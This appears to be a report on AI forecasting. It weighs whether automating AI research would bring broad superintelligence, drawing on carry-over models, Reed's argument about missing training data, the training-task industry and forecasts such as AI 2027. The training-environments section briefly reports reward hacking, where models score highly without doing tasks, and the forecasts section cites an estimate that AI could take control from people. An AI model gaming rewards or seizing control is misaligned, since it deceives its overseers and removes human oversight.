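If chips and money lasted and automated research kept getting faster, AI companies would soon have systems far better than any person at AI research. But superintelligence also has to far exceed the best people at medicine, law, management and almost every other intellectual field, which the research feedback loop doesn't require. A model can design a better successor without knowing how to run a hospital, and the successor may be better only at designing models. Broad automation requires even more, because it includes manual work.

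The argument that automated AI research can come first therefore needs an extra step, from AI that is excellent at AI research to AI that is excellent at nearly everything.

### Narrow and broad capabilities

Cunningham and colleagues distinguish between narrow and broad capabilities. More efficient algorithms can improve both, but in one version of their model only narrow capabilities contribute to further AI research. Research can therefore keep accelerating even if broad capabilities hardly change.

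Broad capabilities accelerate as well only if

E + s > 1

E is the strength of the research loop. When algorithms become 1% more efficient, the amount of efficiency they gain each month rises by E%. If E is above 1, research accelerates by itself, as it does in the earlier equation when r is above 1. The carry-over is how much broad capabilities improve when algorithms become 1% more efficient, and s is the percentage by which the carry-over changes with each such gain.

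If the carry-over stays constant (s = 0), broad capabilities accelerate whenever research does. If it shrinks (s < 0), research has to accelerate fast enough to make up for the loss.

For example, suppose r is 1.5, near the middle of Ho and Whitfill's central estimates. By the formula used earlier, research gets about 26% faster with each doubling of efficiency, and ten times as fast after ten doublings. What happens to broad progress depends on the carry-over:

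| Change in the carry-over with each doubling | Pace of broad progress after ten doublings, compared with the start |
|---|---|
| None | 10 times |
| Falls by 10% | 3.5 times |
| Falls by 20% | 1.1 times |
| Falls by 30% | 0.3 times |

In the last row, AI research is ten times as fast as before, while progress in everything else has slowed by more than two thirds.

Cunningham and colleagues' best guess for AI capabilities as a whole is that s is close to zero. Scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index have risen by roughly the same number of points each time training compute has multiplied by a given factor, and they assume that better algorithms have the same effect as more compute. This gives some support to the view that automated AI research can come first. But nobody has measured whether gains are still carrying over to fields like management or medicine, and the index is little help because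 a computer can mark most of the benchmarks it combines.

They also admit that the split is a simplification. An acceleration in "narrow" capabilities would probably include much of mathematics and most programming, because those are easy to check too. They think this narrow acceleration is more likely in the near term than a broad one.

### Growth spurts

Even AI research could advance in the growth spurts that Cunningham and colleagues expect, which end once AI runs out of the improvements that are easy for it. Suppose training has two parts whose computing costs add up. Its overall efficiency, A, then depends on the efficiency of each part:

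1/A = 1/A₁ + 1/A₂

When a model learns by practising, for example, some of the compute goes on generating attempts and some on updating the model. Suppose each takes half, and AI can make only the generation more efficient. Making generation ten times as efficient cuts the total compute needed to 55% of the original amount, so training becomes 1.8 times as efficient. Another tenfold improvement cuts it to 50.5%, which raises training efficiency by only 9% more, and a third raises it by less than 1%.

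Progress speeds up again if AI learns to improve whatever was the bottleneck. Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to help most where results are easy to check, such as making a finished model cheaper to run. They expect it to help less with new model designs, which researchers can test only by training a model.

The discoveries that take the most resources may be the ones that general intelligence needs. Automated researchers might find hundreds of ways to raise benchmark scores but never find a method that lets a model learn quickly in an unfamiliar setting. Research would then look very productive for a while, but the resulting models would still be poor at most jobs.

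### Reed's argument

The fullest case that automated research is not enough comes from Reed (2026), in *The Goodhart Singularity*, an essay published in May. The title refers to Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target. Reed expects AI that improves itself in isolation to get better and better at tests while only appearing to approach superintelligence. The argument goes roughly like this:

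1. AI gets good at the tasks it practises, and skill at one task doesn't reliably bring skill at others.
2. AI companies lack the data that models would need to practise most kinds of work.
3. Learning more from each example doesn't help much, because for most work the relevant examples don't exist.
4. Simulations can't supply them either, partly because AI can't tell whether it is improving at a job it has never seen done properly.
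5. So the data will come only from using AI throughout the economy, or from AI companies rebuilding parts of the economy themselves.

The internet has better training data for programming than for most other work. It contains enormous amounts of code, and writing code is the job itself. For most other work, it contains descriptions and advice but no step-by-step record of anyone doing it. Reed compares this to training a chess program on commentary instead of games. Reed also reports that Claude can write persuasively about strategy in the board game Dominion but isn't great at playing it.

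Reed also suggests imagining how good AI would be at programming if the internet had never existed. Companies would have had to pay people to write the missing code, which Reed guesses would have taken tens of billions of hours. On this view, companies would still have to pay people to produce the data for nearly every other occupation.

To show how tests can mislead, Reed cites a finding that software maintainers would have rejected almost half of the solutions that automatic graders had accepted on SWE-bench, a benchmark of programming problems. Checking is relatively easy in programming, so an isolated laboratory would have much more trouble judging whether its newest model was a better politician or restaurant manager.

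Reed's most ambitious claim, which draws on the economist Friedrich Hayek, is that some information can't exist until people act. A restaurant finds out whether customers want a new dish by putting it on the menu. The answer isn't available to any simulator, however intelligent, because the customers haven't decided yet.

The Hayekian point isn't enough to establish Reed's conclusion. Human managers can't look up their customers' future choices either, and a superintelligent manager would only have to predict those choices much better than human managers do. Still, the best managers have spent years watching how customers react, and an isolated AI would start without that experience.

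The claim about missing data is more important but less certain. Reed calls it partly a guess and warns at the start of the essay that it makes bombastic claims. Some of the support comes from Erdil and Barnett's company, Mechanize, which sells training tasks. The company says one engineer spends a week on a task that fixes a single failure in a leading model.

*Automation's Asymptote*, a June 2026 article in the investment newsletter MBI Deep Dives, endorsed the argument and contrasted it with the roughly one trillion dollars a year that companies are spending to automate office work.

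### Why some skills improve faster than others

Reed's argument depends on how models learn. Training on text and expert demonstrations gave AI much of its early ability, but Chan and colleagues report that the supply of internet data is growing too slowly to support even the current rate of progress beyond 2028. People may also struggle to demonstrate skills beyond their own.

Companies therefore rely increasingly on reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts a task many times, a grader scores the attempts, and training makes the successful approaches more likely. A model trained this way can surpass its teachers, but only if the grader is accurate and some of the attempts succeed.

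Mathematics and programming suit this method well. A proof checker that takes a minute per attempt can mark more than 500,000 attempts a year, even one at a time. Six-month clinical trials run one after another give two results a year. A company's new strategy may take years to succeed or fail, and nobody can be sure how much of the result was due to the strategy. Robots learn in real time and can break things as they do. Running many trials at once produces more results, but it doesn't shorten the wait for each one.

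A model has to succeed at a task some of the time to learn from it. For an article in Epoch AI's newsletter, Barber and Denain interviewed 18 people at AI companies and at firms that build training tasks. Several wanted models to succeed at least 2% or 3% of the time, or at least once in 64 or 128 attempts. If a model succeeds once in a thousand attempts, about 94% of batches of 64 attempts contain no success, and the model learns nothing from those batches. Someone then has to show it how to do the task, or build easier tasks that lead up to it.

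In his June 2026 essay *The data black hole at the center of AI*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel argues that AI progress depends on huge quantities of human expertise. He describes hundreds of experts producing examples and marking schemes for each skill, even one as modest as turning old documents into polished Word files. Leading models train on tens or hundreds of trillions of words or word fragments, which Patel puts at close to a million times the roughly 200 million a person hears and reads by adulthood.

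Bigger models alone wouldn't close the gap. In the standard formula for how models improve, the avoidable error has one part that shrinks as the model grows and another that shrinks as the data grow. An infinitely large model would remove the first part, so the second could be larger and the model could reach the same total error with less data. But Patel calculates that it would still need about a tenth of the data. If he is right, learning as efficiently as people do will require a different method.

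Patel also points out that the best open models trail the best closed ones by only about four months. A rival can train on a model's outputs more easily than it can copy the developer's private methods. Patel reasons that catching up would be harder if those methods mattered most. This is suggestive at best, since rivals can also learn these methods by hiring one another's staff and reading the same research.

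### Training tasks made from real jobs

An industry has grown up to supply the missing practice. Barber and Denain describe copies of Airbnb, Excel and the Bloomberg terminal (which financial firms use to look up market data). In these copies, a model might search for the cheapest two-bedroom flat or compile companies' growth rates, and a program checks the answer. Mathematics and programming tasks came first, and office work such as filing expense reports and updating customer records is now a major area of growth.

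Most tasks cost between $200 and $2,000 each. A simple copy of a website costs about $20,000, and a good copy of a complicated product such as the messaging service Slack might cost $300,000. Anthropic had reportedly discussed spending more than $1 billion on such training environments in a year. At $200 to $2,000 per task, $1 billion would buy between 500,000 and 5 million practice tasks, or about 20 to 200 for each of O\*NET's 23,850 entries. Many of those entries involve physical work, and 200 examples may be far too few for a difficult skill. But a large AI company can clearly afford training tasks that cover ordinary office work.

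Quality is a bigger problem than money for training environments. Barber and Denain's interviewees worried most about reward hacking, in which a model gets a high score without doing the task, for instance by finding the solution online. Preventing this takes many rounds of corrections. Some suppliers also sell copies of websites with so many bugs that they are useless for training.

Tasks beyond human ability are another difficulty. When a model never succeeds at a task, the task may be too hard for now or impossible. One founder's solution is to have another person try the task without seeing the answer. That won't work for a task no person can do, unless the answer is easy to check once somebody has found it, as in mathematics.

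For common office work, this industry looks more like a substitute for broad deployment than evidence that AI can't do without it. Developers can pay accountants to write practice tasks without first selling AI to most accountancy firms. This is a very inefficient way to learn, but that doesn't matter much because, as the Dwarkesh Podcast essay explains, a company can spread the cost of teaching a skill once over billions of uses.

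AI companies still need to work with people and businesses in the wider economy. Practising accountants have to explain what good work looks like, and software companies know the unusual cases in their own products. Barber and Denain mention Anthropic's partnership with Benchling, which makes software for biologists, and OpenAI's partnerships with the online commerce companies Shopify and Stripe. Businesses can also refuse access, as Amazon has done by blocking most AI agents from its site and suing the AI company Perplexity over a shopping agent.

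Reed recognises that an AI company could build its own factories and have workers wear cameras and motion sensors, but expects this to be slow and expensive. Jobs also change as AI takes over parts of them, so some tasks that AI needs to practise next may not exist until people have used it for earlier ones. That is a good reason to think paid practice tasks can't completely replace real use.

However, if Reed is right about data, AI needs access to a wide variety of work, which is a much weaker requirement than automating most jobs. A system could learn a lot about running hospitals from fifty hospitals, while thousands of others carried on as before. AI companies already have some contact with the wider economy, since about half of US workers use AI in their jobs, according to Gallup. But those workers' conversations rarely reveal whether the AI's advice worked, so they are less useful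 for training than their number suggests.

### How uneven AI's abilities are

Cunningham and colleagues suggest that faster progress in narrow capabilities might solve old puzzles in mathematics and help create new materials while progress in messier fields stayed slow. AI's abilities are uneven even within AI research. The researchers cite developers' own tests of models such as Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, in which AI generally did better on optimisation problems than people who had 8 to 40 hours to work on them, but solved few complex debugging problems.

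AI needs far more practice than people do to learn physical skills. The Dwarkesh Podcast essay points out that a person can learn to operate a robot arm by remote control within hours, while millions of hours of recorded demonstrations had not taught AI to do complex, open-ended tasks with robots. A teenager learns to drive with about 20 hours of practice. Even if the teenager's first 16 years of seeing and moving around count as practice, self-driving cars have needed at least a thousand times as much data.

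Training on mathematics tasks may not help much with such skills. A founder told Barber and Denain that it improves other skills less than some other kinds of training do.

Slow feedback should be less of an obstacle in a field with good archives. In forecasting, for example, it often takes months to learn whether a prediction about an election, war or market was right. But the answer is usually clear once a question closes, and developers can test a model on thousands of past questions if its training data end before the answers became known.

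Much other work leaves few records. A manager also has to persuade customers and colleagues and deal with the consequences of each decision, so past cases are a poorer substitute for experience.

### How automated researchers might get round the data problem

People who expect AI research to be automated first can accept that current training methods may not work for every job, because they can expect automated researchers to find better ones. According to Patel, AI companies themselves plan to automate AI research first, then have the automated researchers work out how AI can learn from far fewer examples.

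One reader on the Dwarkesh Podcast site called this plan circular, because it relies on inefficient learners to discover efficient learning. Another answered that an inefficient search can still succeed and would just be expensive. The second reader is right that the plan isn't circular, since a designer doesn't need the ability it is designing. For example, people built calculators that do arithmetic far faster than people can. That doesn't show whether automated researchers would succeed, or how soon.

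Other readers thought the gap was smaller than Patel claimed. His calculation concerns how well a model predicts text, which people are bad at. A model given a description of an unfamiliar language in its prompt can pick up much of it at once, perhaps more efficiently than a person would. Small improvements in predicting text might also make a model suddenly better at learning from a prompt once it passed some threshold, but none of the readers gave evidence for a threshold.

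Reed argues that better learning methods can't make up for a lack of relevant data, because learning a thousand times more from each example gives nothing when there are no examples. Reed also argues that researchers can't tell which learning method is best without testing the methods on a varied set of real problems.

The first answer is too strong, because there is usually something to learn from. A new employee arrives without any records of the firm's work, reads some documents, watches colleagues, makes mistakes and is often useful within months. An AI that learned as efficiently as people do could learn the same way. The second answer is better, but a laboratory could set more varied problems than Reed allows. It could remove all the accountancy from a model's training data, then measure how quickly the model learned accountancy from a textbook and fifty worked cases. It could repeat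 the test with chemistry, contract law and a newly invented board game. These tests would favour methods that learn quickly across many fields, though only fields with usable records.

Simulation is also likely to improve. Better programmers, human or artificial, can build more faithful copies of office software. Simulated practice should also help with engineering and robotics, because physics is the same everywhere. It will probably help least with work involving patients, voters and customers, for the reasons Reed gives.

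One general discovery might also improve many skills at once. The transformer began as a design for machine translation and now underlies AI for writing, programming and images. Similarly, Cunningham and colleagues allow that a narrow system optimized only to raise its benchmark scores might discover how to make a model learn continually while people use it. In their model, such a discovery would sharply raise the carry-over after a period of decline. This rise would be hard to predict from earlier measurements.

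Finally, AI could learn other trades after it had become superhuman at research. Copies of one system could work in many places and pool what they learned. A doctor who works 2,000 hours a year for 40 years gets 80,000 hours of experience, and a thousand copies could together work that many hours in two weeks. But they couldn't learn in two weeks whether a treatment prevents a relapse five years later, and much of what they saw would overlap. They would also need permission to work in hospitals. Technologik's *Musings on Recursive Self-Improvement* lists court cases, regulation, old computer systems and political opposition among the things that slow deployment, and a better learning method wouldn't remove any of them.

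### Which kind of superintelligence each side needs

The two sides often mean different things by superintelligence. The research-first argument is strongest if superintelligence means an ability to learn. Under that definition, a system would be superintelligent if it could outdo the best people in almost any intellectual field soon after taking it up, even if it had never worked in most of those fields. AI companies might build such a system while nearly everyone else still had a job.

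Reed's argument works only if superintelligence is defined by present performance, so that a system must outdo the best managers at management before it counts as superintelligent at management. This report's definition is closer to Reed's. It requires actual skill in many fields, and so probably some practice in them, but it doesn't require AI to have replaced the people who work in them.

AI that far exceeded people only at mathematics, programming and AI research would meet neither definition. Chan and colleagues think AI could become superhuman in such narrow fields long before it becomes superhuman in general, which would give society more time to respond. Narrowly superhuman AI could still be dangerous, especially in computer security.

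How long the learning would take matters as much as the definition. Reed denies that general superintelligence would follow *rapidly* from automated research, but does not call it impossible. Someone could accept most of Reed's essay and still expect superintelligence before AI had taken over most jobs. They might, for example, expect AI companies to automate their research in 2028 and their systems then to spend three years practising in hospitals, courts and offices.

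## Forecasts of when and in what order

Few forecasters date a whole sequence of milestones. Most name a year for one milestone, such as AI that can replace a company's researchers or AI that can do every office job, and say little about what else will have happened by then. Forecasts of 2027 and 2050 may therefore refer to different events.

### AI 2027 and its revisions

The best-known research-first forecast is AI 2027, a scenario the AI Futures Project published in April 2025. As the group summarises it in *Our first project*, AI takes over all coding in early 2027 and an intelligence explosion follows late that year. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* reports that Daniel Kokotajlo founded the group, a small non-profit, after leaving OpenAI in 2024.

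The forecasters dated the steps in between by first estimating how many years people would need for each step without help from AI. They then estimated how much faster algorithms would improve once AI reached each milestone.

| Milestone | Date in the scenario | Years people alone would need from the previous milestone | Speed of algorithmic progress, compared with people alone |
|---|---|---|---|
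| Superhuman coder | March 2027 | – | 5 times |
| Superhuman AI researcher | August 2027 | 4 | 25 times |
| Superintelligent AI researcher | November 2027 | 19 | 250 times |
| Superintelligence in every field | December 2027 | 95 | 2,000 times |

People alone would need 118 years for the three steps. In the scenario they take about nine months, because each milestone speeds up the work on the next. If the work stayed at five times the speed of people alone, the steps would take about 24 years.

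Reed's objection about missing data applies most strongly to the last step, from an AI that is superb at AI research to one that is superb at everything. AI 2027 allows a month or two for this step. FutureSearch contributed forecasts to the scenario, including one for the step from automated engineers to automated researchers, and put less weight on early dates than the AI Futures team did.

*Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, February 2026) found that measurable quantities were advancing at about 65% of the pace predicted in the AI 2027 scenario. If the scenario's takeoff runs from the start to the end of 2027, it begins 21 months after the scenario was published and ends after 33. Dividing by 0.65 gives 32 and 51 months, so the takeoff would run from late 2027 to mid-2029, the dates Lifland and Kokotajlo reported. They later raised the estimate to about 75%, which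 would move the dates to August 2027 and the end of 2028.

In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) moved their forecasts sharply earlier on 10 November, days after METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before. They calculate from METR's figures that AI was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7, five months earlier than in the AI 2027 scenario.

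Their main milestone is again the superhuman AI researcher, defined roughly as AI that a company would choose over the world's best human researchers if it could have only one. All the authors think this will probably arrive in 2027 unless companies deliberately slow down. They also give a 35% to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will exist before 2028. On this forecast, AI becomes able to automate office work within months of becoming able to automate AI research, when most offices have barely begun to hand their work over to it.

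They reach these dates in several ways:

| Method | When the superhuman AI researcher arrives |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent improvement in AI's research judgement in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Extend the share of Anthropic's research at each level of automation | Late 2027 |
| Extend the growth in uplift per point on the capabilities index | July or December 2027 |
| Extend the uplift that staff report, exponentially | Mid-2028 |
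| Use the project's full model, given that AI was speeding up progress 1.7 times in November 2026 | February 2027 |

The straight-line method gives 2027 even without assuming any further acceleration. But the methods agree partly because they share data, most of which concern one company over about a year. The full model puts AI's research judgement in September 2026 at about the level of a median researcher. That fits badly with AI models' near-chance scores on TASTE, though TASTE tests only how well they judge safety proposals.

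The size of the revision is a reason for caution. Less than three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of the model, Kokotajlo's, gave less than a 4% chance of a 1.7-fold speed-up by November. Suppose the chance was 4%, and that a study like METR's would report such a speed-up 90% of the time if it existed and 10% of the time if it didn't. The report would then raise the chance to about 27%. Lifland and colleagues instead conclude that something in their model was wrong, and look for the error. This is reasonable if METR's redacted evidence is as strong as METR believes.

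### Other forecasts that put AI research first

Chan and colleagues tentatively expect AI to complete research projects lasting months by mid-2028. They extend the recent trend in METR's time horizon, which has doubled about every three months since 2024, compared with about every seven months before that. In May 2026, METR measured a horizon of just over three hours for Claude Mythos Preview at an 80% success rate. Doubling every three months from there gives about 1,250 hours by mid-2028, or seven months of full-time work, while doubling every seven months gives about 40 hours, or one week.

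Todd notes in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that the test can't measure either trend that far, because its longest task takes about 30 hours. One of Todd's readers added that a junior programmer who can handle tasks lasting several weeks isn't necessarily ready to plan a year-long project.

Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, gives odds of over 60% that an AI model will fully train its successor by the end of 2028. In Axios' *Behind the Curtain*, Clark describes telling a system to make a better version of itself, after which it "just goes off and does that completely autonomously". He forecasts automation, but not how much it would speed up progress. An AI might take as long as people do to train its successor, and the successor might be no better at other work, such as law. Axios points out that such warnings suit Anthropic's image as the responsible AI company.

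Cotra gives the shortest forecast. She wrote in November 2026 that if acceleration compounds, "the naive extrapolation implies superintelligence within a year". The caveats "if" and "naive" are hers, and she calls the tenfold uplift she starts from very uncertain.

Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* estimates the size of the acceleration but gives no dates. It puts the chance at roughly 60% that, once AI has automated AI research, better software alone will produce more than three years of AI progress in less than one year. It gives only about a 20% chance of more than ten years of progress in one. AI 2027 forecasts 118 years of human work in nine months, which is far more extreme, even allowing for the difference between years of human work and years of AI progress. Someone could therefore accept Forethought's case for an explosion and still think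 AI 2027's last steps are much too fast.

*Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) collects other forecasts from the weeks after METR's assessment. Paul Christiano now thinks AI could take control from people within 6 to 12 months. Dwarkesh Patel, who stressed in June how inefficiently AI learns, expects superintelligence by 2030. Mowshowitz puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%. If AI caused world output to double in one year before 2030, the takeoff would probably count as fast by Christiano's 2018 test, since output has been growing at only about 3% a year.

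### Slower forecasts

Ege Erdil's 2025 essay *The case for multi-decade AI timelines* is the best-known argument for the other side. At about that time, Erdil's median date for AI able to do all remote work was around 2045. Erdil stressed the abilities AI still lacked and the chips faster research would need, as in the later essay with Barnett. The forecast predates the large increase in AI-written code and the acceleration at Anthropic, so it is better evidence of what a sceptic expected in early 2025 than of what one should expect now.

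The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) is a newer and broader source. It reports answers given in April and May 2026 by a panel of AI scientists, economists, industry leaders and others, together with superforecasters, people with an excellent record of predicting world events. It defines AGI as a commercially available system that outperforms 90% of professionals on at least 90% of their non-physical tasks, in every mainly non-physical occupation, and costs no more than five times as much as the people.

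The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system existed. Assuming they would, the median year was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039. Combining these medians gives an overall chance of roughly 20% by 2039 and 40% by 2050. Superforecasters' median year was 2047.

The same panel forecast near-term progress poorly. The median expert expected AI's 80% time horizon to reach 3.4 hours by the end of 2026, but METR published the three-hour result for Mythos Preview on 8 May, before the survey closed. Experts saw a 50% chance of reaching eight hours by 2030, and superforecasters saw the same chance by 2028. Even at the old doubling time of seven months, the time horizon would grow from Mythos Preview's level to eight hours in early 2027.

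| Forecast | Milestone | Date or odds | Method | Order of events |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI 2027, from the AI Futures Project | Superintelligence | December 2027 | Human working time for each step, divided by AI's speed-up | AI research first |
| Lifland and colleagues | Superhuman AI researcher | Probably 2027 | Several extrapolations and a model | AI research first, ability to do office work soon after |
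| Chan and colleagues | Research projects lasting months | Mid-2028 | Time-horizon trend | AI research may well come first |
| Clark, in Axios | AI trains its successor unaided | Over 60% by end of 2028 | Judgement | AI research automated; other work left open |
| Cotra | Superintelligence | Within a year, if acceleration compounds | Extrapolation of uplift | AI research first |
| Erdil | All remote work automatable | Around 2045 | Missing abilities, need for chips | Much ordinary work before full research automation |
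| Forecasting Research Institute | AGI on sale for all non-physical occupations | 2050 (experts), 2047 (superforecasters), if before 2100 | Survey | None stated |

### METR's pilot study

METR (2025) and the same institute asked 8 experts and 10 superforecasters how likely it was that the pace of AI progress would triple. They defined this as effective compute growing as much in some two-year period before 2029 as it had in the six years from the start of 2018. If it had grown tenfold a year over those six years, for example, it would have to grow a millionfold in two. The median expert gave this a 20% chance and the median superforecaster 8%.

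A doubling at one company doesn't meet that standard, but it comes closer than it seems to. METR measured Anthropic's doubling against the pace of 2024 and 2025, which was probably already faster than the pace of 2018 to 2024. If it was 1.5 times as fast, doubling it gives three times the 2018 to 2024 pace. The new pace would still have to last two years, and an index of benchmark scores tracks effective compute imperfectly. Even so, 8% now looks much too low, and 20% probably does too.

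The participants also said how their odds would change if AI beat human researchers at open-ended projects lasting a month. Superforecasters would raise theirs from 8% to 18%, and experts would barely change theirs, from 20% to 20.5%, which would close most of the gap between the groups. Success at day-long tasks would have changed their odds little, because many expected it anyway. At Anthropic, the acceleration came before AI could make fully autonomous contributions to the most important work, so success at month-long projects may be less necessary than the superforecasters' answers suggest.

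The two groups differed far more about the rest of the world. METR asked about extreme events, such as global energy use halving or doubling in a year, or a disaster on the scale of COVID. The superforecasters' median probability was below 0.5% for every event, and the experts' was above 18%. The gap remained even when forecasters assumed a threefold or tenfold acceleration. Experts generally took a threefold acceleration to mean AGI, while many superforecasters expected physical barriers and human intervention to limit its effects. These superforecasters could therefore accept automated AI research and still expect slow change outside the laboratory. The medians are fragile because there were only 18 participants, and some of their answers differed by several orders of magnitude.

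### How earlier forecasts have done

Most forecasters have recently expected too little of AI. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compares forecasts with the results of the past 18 months:

| Quantity | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath, a hard mathematics benchmark | 32% by end of 2026 (Todd, higher than most) | 94% by September 2026 |
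| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a hard programming benchmark | 23% by end of 2026 (Todd, higher than most) | 53% by end of 2025 |
| AI solves a problem like the Millennium Prize problems | About 2054 (median of over 1,000 AI researchers) | September 2026 |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic together | $90 billion by end of 2026 (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| Share of work tasks done with AI's help | 4% by end of 2025 (most forecasters) | 5.7% |
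| GDP and employment | No large effect yet (most forecasters) | No large effect yet |

Superforecasters and the public did worst, and AI experts did somewhat better. Company leaders were a little too optimistic, as what they expected in six months typically took six to 18 months. AI 2027 has also done well, though it underestimated revenue. It predicted that the largest AI company would be earning $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic was earning about $65 billion.

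People who closely study automated research underestimated it too. Mowshowitz reports that Ryan Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up progress by only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026. Older forecasts, by contrast, predicted AGI too early. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) notes that Hans Moravec, who compared computers' speed with the brain's, predicted in 1988 that AGI would arrive in 2010, and in 1999 moved the date to 2040.

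These benchmark errors are weak evidence of which work AI will automate first. For example, a forecaster might have predicted at the start of 2025 that AI would automate AI research in five years and most office work in eleven. If both happened twice as fast, in mid-2027 and mid-2030, the dates would be badly wrong but the order would be right. Another forecaster who predicted the opposite order could have made the same errors about benchmarks.

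The benchmarks in Todd's review also mostly test mathematics and programming, so they can't show whether AI is getting better at management equally fast. Revenue is ambiguous because a company's total doesn't show which customers it came from. A billion dollars from programmers might mean that AI research is close to automation, while the same amount from insurers might mean that ordinary office work is close.

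The last row of the table is more informative, because it shows that forecasters greatly underestimated what AI could do but were about right on how little the economy would change. This supports the view that adoption lags well behind ability, though it can't show whether AI will eventually need adoption to keep improving.

### Where the forecasts part ways

Forecasters who accept METR's doubling still disagree about how productive AI has made researchers. Tadepalli (2026), in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, tests the high estimates by asking what a company would give up to keep its best AI. Under Greenblatt's formula, if AI makes researchers seven times as fast, research goes about 2.9 times as fast (7^0.55 ≈ 2.9). Losing 91% of experiment compute would slow research by the same factor, so a company with that speedup should prefer losing the compute to losing its AI. By a similar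 calculation, it should be willing to fire 98% of its researchers rather than lose its AI.

OpenAI asked its own researchers how much of their team's compute or headcount they would give up to use the newest models instead of GPT-5.2. The median answer was 30% of compute or 40% of headcount. Tadepalli calculates that this implies an uplift of only about 1.3, which would speed up overall progress by about a tenth. The comparison leaves out whatever GPT-5.2 already contributed, and people may be reluctant to say they would give up 40% of their colleagues. But it is a useful check on polls in which staff report an uplift of 12.

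Extra chips could also account for part of the doubling. Tadepalli calculates from Greenblatt's model that if experiment compute grew at twice its usual rate, overall progress would be 1.24 times as fast, even with no change in how much AI helps. Google DeepMind's recent recovery is another reason for doubt. Its public models have caught up with those of OpenAI and Anthropic, which should have pulled further ahead if better internal models gave a company a decisive advantage in research.

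These disputes change forecasts of when AI research will be automated by perhaps a few years, but disagreement about the step from there to general superintelligence can change the final date by decades. Suppose everyone agreed that AI would automate AI research at the end of 2027. Someone who expects the resulting discoveries to carry over to every field could predict superintelligence in early 2028. Someone who expects AI to need three years of practice in other fields first would predict the end of 2030, and someone who thinks AI must first spread through most of the economy might predict 2045.

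As Tadepalli observes, METR's assessment contains no evidence about this step, which is just another research milestone in the AI Futures Project's model. If someone already thought AI would get stuck there, Anthropic's speedup is no reason to change their mind. Lifland and colleagues' odds of 35% to 65% for white-collar work before 2028 therefore need an argument beyond the one for superhuman AI researchers in 2027.

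Different definitions explain some of the remaining gap between the forecasts. A superhuman AI researcher could work inside one company without customers knowing, whereas the forecasting panel's AGI must be for sale at a limited price and good enough to convince most of the panel.

### What to watch until the end of 2028

Knowing whether a company's progress kept accelerating without faster growth in its chip supply would do more to settle the order than another record in mathematics or programming, which would hardly help. If its models gained 40 points a year on the Epoch Capabilities Index, instead of the recent 14 or so, and the company's records showed no unusual growth in compute for training or experiments, the case for automated AI research coming first would be much stronger. If progress rose and fell with chip deliveries, research would appear to depend on whoever paid for the chips.

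Progress in skills outside AI research would be just as informative. A new training method that let a model learn an unfamiliar profession from a few dozen cases would undermine the argument that superintelligence needs broad deployment. If models improved mainly in trades where companies had bought thousands of examples or already had many customers, Reed's view would look right.

Signs of broad automation in the wider economy would include robots taking over physical jobs and, outside a recession, large productivity gains and falling employment across many kinds of office work. The share of work tasks done with AI's help, which Todd expects to reach 12% by 2027, is a weaker sign. Another baseline is the forecasting panel's earlier survey, the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*. Its median expert expected people with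 up to a year's experience to remain about 7% of new hires at the largest technology companies through 2040, compared with 15% in 2023.

The price of computing power could rise whether AI automates AI research first or most other work first. In his earlier article, Todd reasons that this price should approach the value of the work AI can do with the computing power. A chip that rents for about $2 an hour can run roughly ten AI workers at GPT-5's level, while an American office worker costs about $50 an hour. Chip rents normally fall by about 30% a year, but in early 2026 they rose by 30% in four months. A rise would point to AI research coming first if AI companies were outbidding everyone else and moving chips from customers to their own research, and to broad automation if banks, hospitals and manufacturers were raising their bids.

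The most direct test may come at Anthropic. Todd, whom Mowshowitz quotes, extrapolates the company's own figures to nearly full automation of its research by the end of 2027. If Claude leads almost all of that research and progress then slows through 2028, the most likely explanation will be that the research needs something Anthropic can't supply by itself. Identifying the shortage, whether of chips or of experience from other work, would show which part of the wider economy the research had to wait for.
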